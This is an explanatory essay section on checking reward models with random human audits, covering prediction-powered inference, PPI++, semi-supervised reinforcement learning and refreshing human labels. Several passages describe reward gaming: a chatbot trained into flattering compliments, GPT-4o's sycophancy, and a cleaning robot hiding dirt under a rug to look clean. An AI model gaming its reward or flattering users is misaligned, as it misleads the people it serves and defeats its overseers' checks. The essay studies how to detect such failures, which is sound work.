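A developer who has a predictor of approval, such as a reward model, can ask people to judge a random sample of answers and use their verdicts to correct the predictor's average. This avoids both relying on the predictor alone and asking people about every answer. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed a general version of this method in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extending an old technique from survey statistics.

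Let f be the predicted verdict and Y the real one, coded 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval. With N items in total and n audited ones,

estimate = (average f over all N items) + (average of Y − f over the n audited items).

The second term measures how much the predictor overstates or understates approval. The standard error is

√(Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N).

Suppose a reward model predicts that people would approve of 80% of 10,000 answers. The developer asks people to judge 200 other answers, drawn at random from the same source, and they approve of 71% of them.

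| Audited answers | People approved | People disapproved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted approval | 138 | 26 | 164 |
| Predicted disapproval | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| Total | 142 | 58 | 200 |

The model predicted approval for 82% of the audited answers, 11 points above the 71% found in the audit. Subtracting those 11 points from its 80% prediction for all 10,000 answers gives a corrected estimate of 69%. This is slightly below the audit's 71% because the model predicted a higher approval rate for the audited answers than for the full set, which suggests that the sample happened to contain better answers than usual.

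The variance of Y − f is 0.138, so the standard error is √(0.138/200 + 0.16/10,000), or 2.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 74%. Without the predictions, the estimate would be 71% with a standard error of 3.2 points, and the developer would need about 292 audited answers to match the precision of the corrected estimate. The uncorrected figure of 80% is wrong, even though its standard error would be only 0.4 points.

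The number of labels saved depends on how good the predictor is. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues used volunteers' classifications of galaxy images, so the target was a kind of committee judgment. Showing that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 human-labelled images with the help of a computer-vision model and 449 without it. In a test on health insurance data, the saving was only 16%, from 6,653 labels to 5,569. In every application they tried, treating the predictions as real data gave a confidence interval that missed the true value.

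A bad predictor can make the estimate less precise. If the reward model's judgments in the example had differed from people's on 50 of the 200 answers instead of 30, with the same average gap, the standard error would have been 3.5 points, which is worse than not using the model at all. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the predictions by a weight λ, whose best value is estimated from the data. Setting λ to 0 leaves the predictor out, and setting it to 1 gives the original correction. Here λ would be about 0.4, and the standard error would fall to 3.0 points.

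The method corrects the average but not the individual predictions, so the developer still wouldn't know which of the 10,000 answers people dislike. It also works only if the predictor wasn't trained on the audited answers, so a developer who uses the audit to improve the reward model needs new verdicts to check the improved version.

Most importantly, the audit has to measure what the developer cares about. Asking GPT-4o's users for another thumbs rating would have confirmed that they liked it. A more useful audit would have had trained readers judge whether each answer in a random sample of conversations was sycophantic. If the rate of sycophantic answers had risen from 5% to 15% between versions, samples of 200 conversations from each would almost certainly have shown an increase.

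### Why an old audit stops working

The correction assumes that the audited answers and the rest come from the same source. Training the chatbot against the reward model breaks this assumption, because it makes overrated answers more common.

Suppose that one answer in 10,000 was originally an extravagant compliment, which the reward model always approves of and people approve of only 25% of the time. An audit of 200 answers had a 98% chance of containing none of them. After training, compliments make up 20% of answers, and the other 80% are as good as before. The figures become:

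| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted approval | 80% | 84% |
| Estimate using the old audit | 69% | 73% |
| Real approval | 69% | 60% |

Approval fell by nine points, though the old audit suggests it rose by four. Auditing 10,000 answers before training wouldn't have helped much, since only about one of them would have been a compliment. Reweighting old data to match a new population sometimes works, but one compliment is far too few to represent a fifth of the new answers. A fresh audit of 200 of the new answers would include about 40 compliments and show the problem clearly.

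The same thing happened more gradually in the overoptimization experiments. A developer therefore needs to repeat the audit as the model changes, especially on the version it plans to release.

### Training on occasional direct judgments

Audits can also supply the reward itself. In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed studying what he called semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which a system receives its true reward on only a small fraction of its attempts but is meant to do well on all of them. When the true reward is missing, the system has to rely on signals that are easier to obtain and learn when they are reliable.

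A cleaning robot's true reward might come from a detailed inspection by its owner. Inspections are slow, so the robot might learn that the owner's answer to "Is the room clean?" usually predicts the result, and that the absence of visible dirt is a quicker but rougher guide. If it hid the mess under a rug, the room would look clean but fail an inspection, so random inspections would teach it that hiding dirt doesn't earn reward. They would also give it a reason to keep the quick signals informative, since it learns more from an owner whose immediate reactions match the final inspection.

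The audit correction shows why a few true rewards can be enough in principle. Let the developer judge each answer with probability p. An unjudged answer receives the predicted reward f, and a judged one receives

f + (Y − f)/p.

The average reward for any answer is then exactly Y, however bad the predictor is. Suppose the reward model gives a compliment f = 1, people disapprove of it (Y = 0), and the developer judges 1% of answers. Out of 100 compliments, 99 receive a reward of 1 and one receives −99, so the average is 0. Because the developer judges answers the model currently gives, the judgments don't go out of date as an old audit does.

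A reward that is usually 1 and occasionally −99 is very noisy, so learning could be slow. A more accurate predictor reduces the noise because the corrections are smaller. Judging more answers also reduces it, but costs more. If a judgment costs ten times as much as generating an answer, judging one answer in ten doubles the total cost.

Researchers have tested several related methods, mostly in robotics. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* considers a robot that can measure its reward in some settings but must keep learning in others where it can't. The Future of Life Institute described the paper's method as the first tractable algorithm for this problem. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2020) trained a reward model on a small number of human annotations and unlabelled recordings. On tasks with a simulated robot arm, the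 resulting policies performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward.

### Refreshing the labels

The more common approach is to keep collecting human comparisons during training and retrain the reward model on them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained systems to play Atari games and control simulated robots this way. People compared short clips of the systems' behaviour, which covered less than 1% of their interactions with the environment. On the simulated robot tasks, about 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward.

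Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start. The system performed poorly because the reward model had never been trained on the behaviour the system later developed. In the game Pong, some systems learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless rallies. The labels in this test came from the game's score rather than from people, so human inconsistency can't explain the failure.

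Anthropic reported a similar benefit for chatbots in 2022. It updated its models about once a week with new human comparisons, many of which compared answers from the latest versions. To check that the benefit didn't come only from having more data, its researchers trained two chatbots using the same number of comparisons. Raters preferred the one whose data included comparisons of newer models' answers.

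These results support refreshing the labels, but they don't show how often developers need to do so. Fresh labels also reproduce the raters' mistakes, such as approving persuasive wrong answers, which Wen and colleagues measured.

### What direct judgments cost

To reduce the standard error in the audit example from 2.7 points to 1, the developer would need about 1,640 human verdicts instead of 200. If each verdict takes a specialist half an hour, that is 820 hours of work, and the developer would have to repeat much of it for each new version.

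The best judgments may also arrive too late. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, or one every two to three months. If a study followed users for six months to see whether the model's advice had helped them, OpenAI would have replaced the version being studied at least twice by the time the results came out. The results could still help OpenAI choose faster signals by showing which ones had predicted the long-term outcome, but it would need to check those signals again after the next round of optimization.

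Random audits are bad at finding rare failures. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, an audit of 200 answers has an 82% chance of missing the problem. The developer would need to check about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Yet at that failure rate, ChatGPT would have given 500,000 dangerous answers a week in 2025 if each of its 500 million weekly users had asked just one question.

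A developer can find more of these failures by auditing suspicious answers more heavily. It might check half of the conversations about medical emergencies and 1% of the others, then weight each checked conversation by one divided by its chance of selection, so that the overall average stays correct. This helps only with failures the developer already suspects. To find others, the developer still needs people to use the model freely before release, as OpenAI's testers did, and a way to follow up vague complaints. After testers said GPT-4o felt slightly off, OpenAI could have asked them for examples and then had other people count how often the same behaviour appeared in a random sample.
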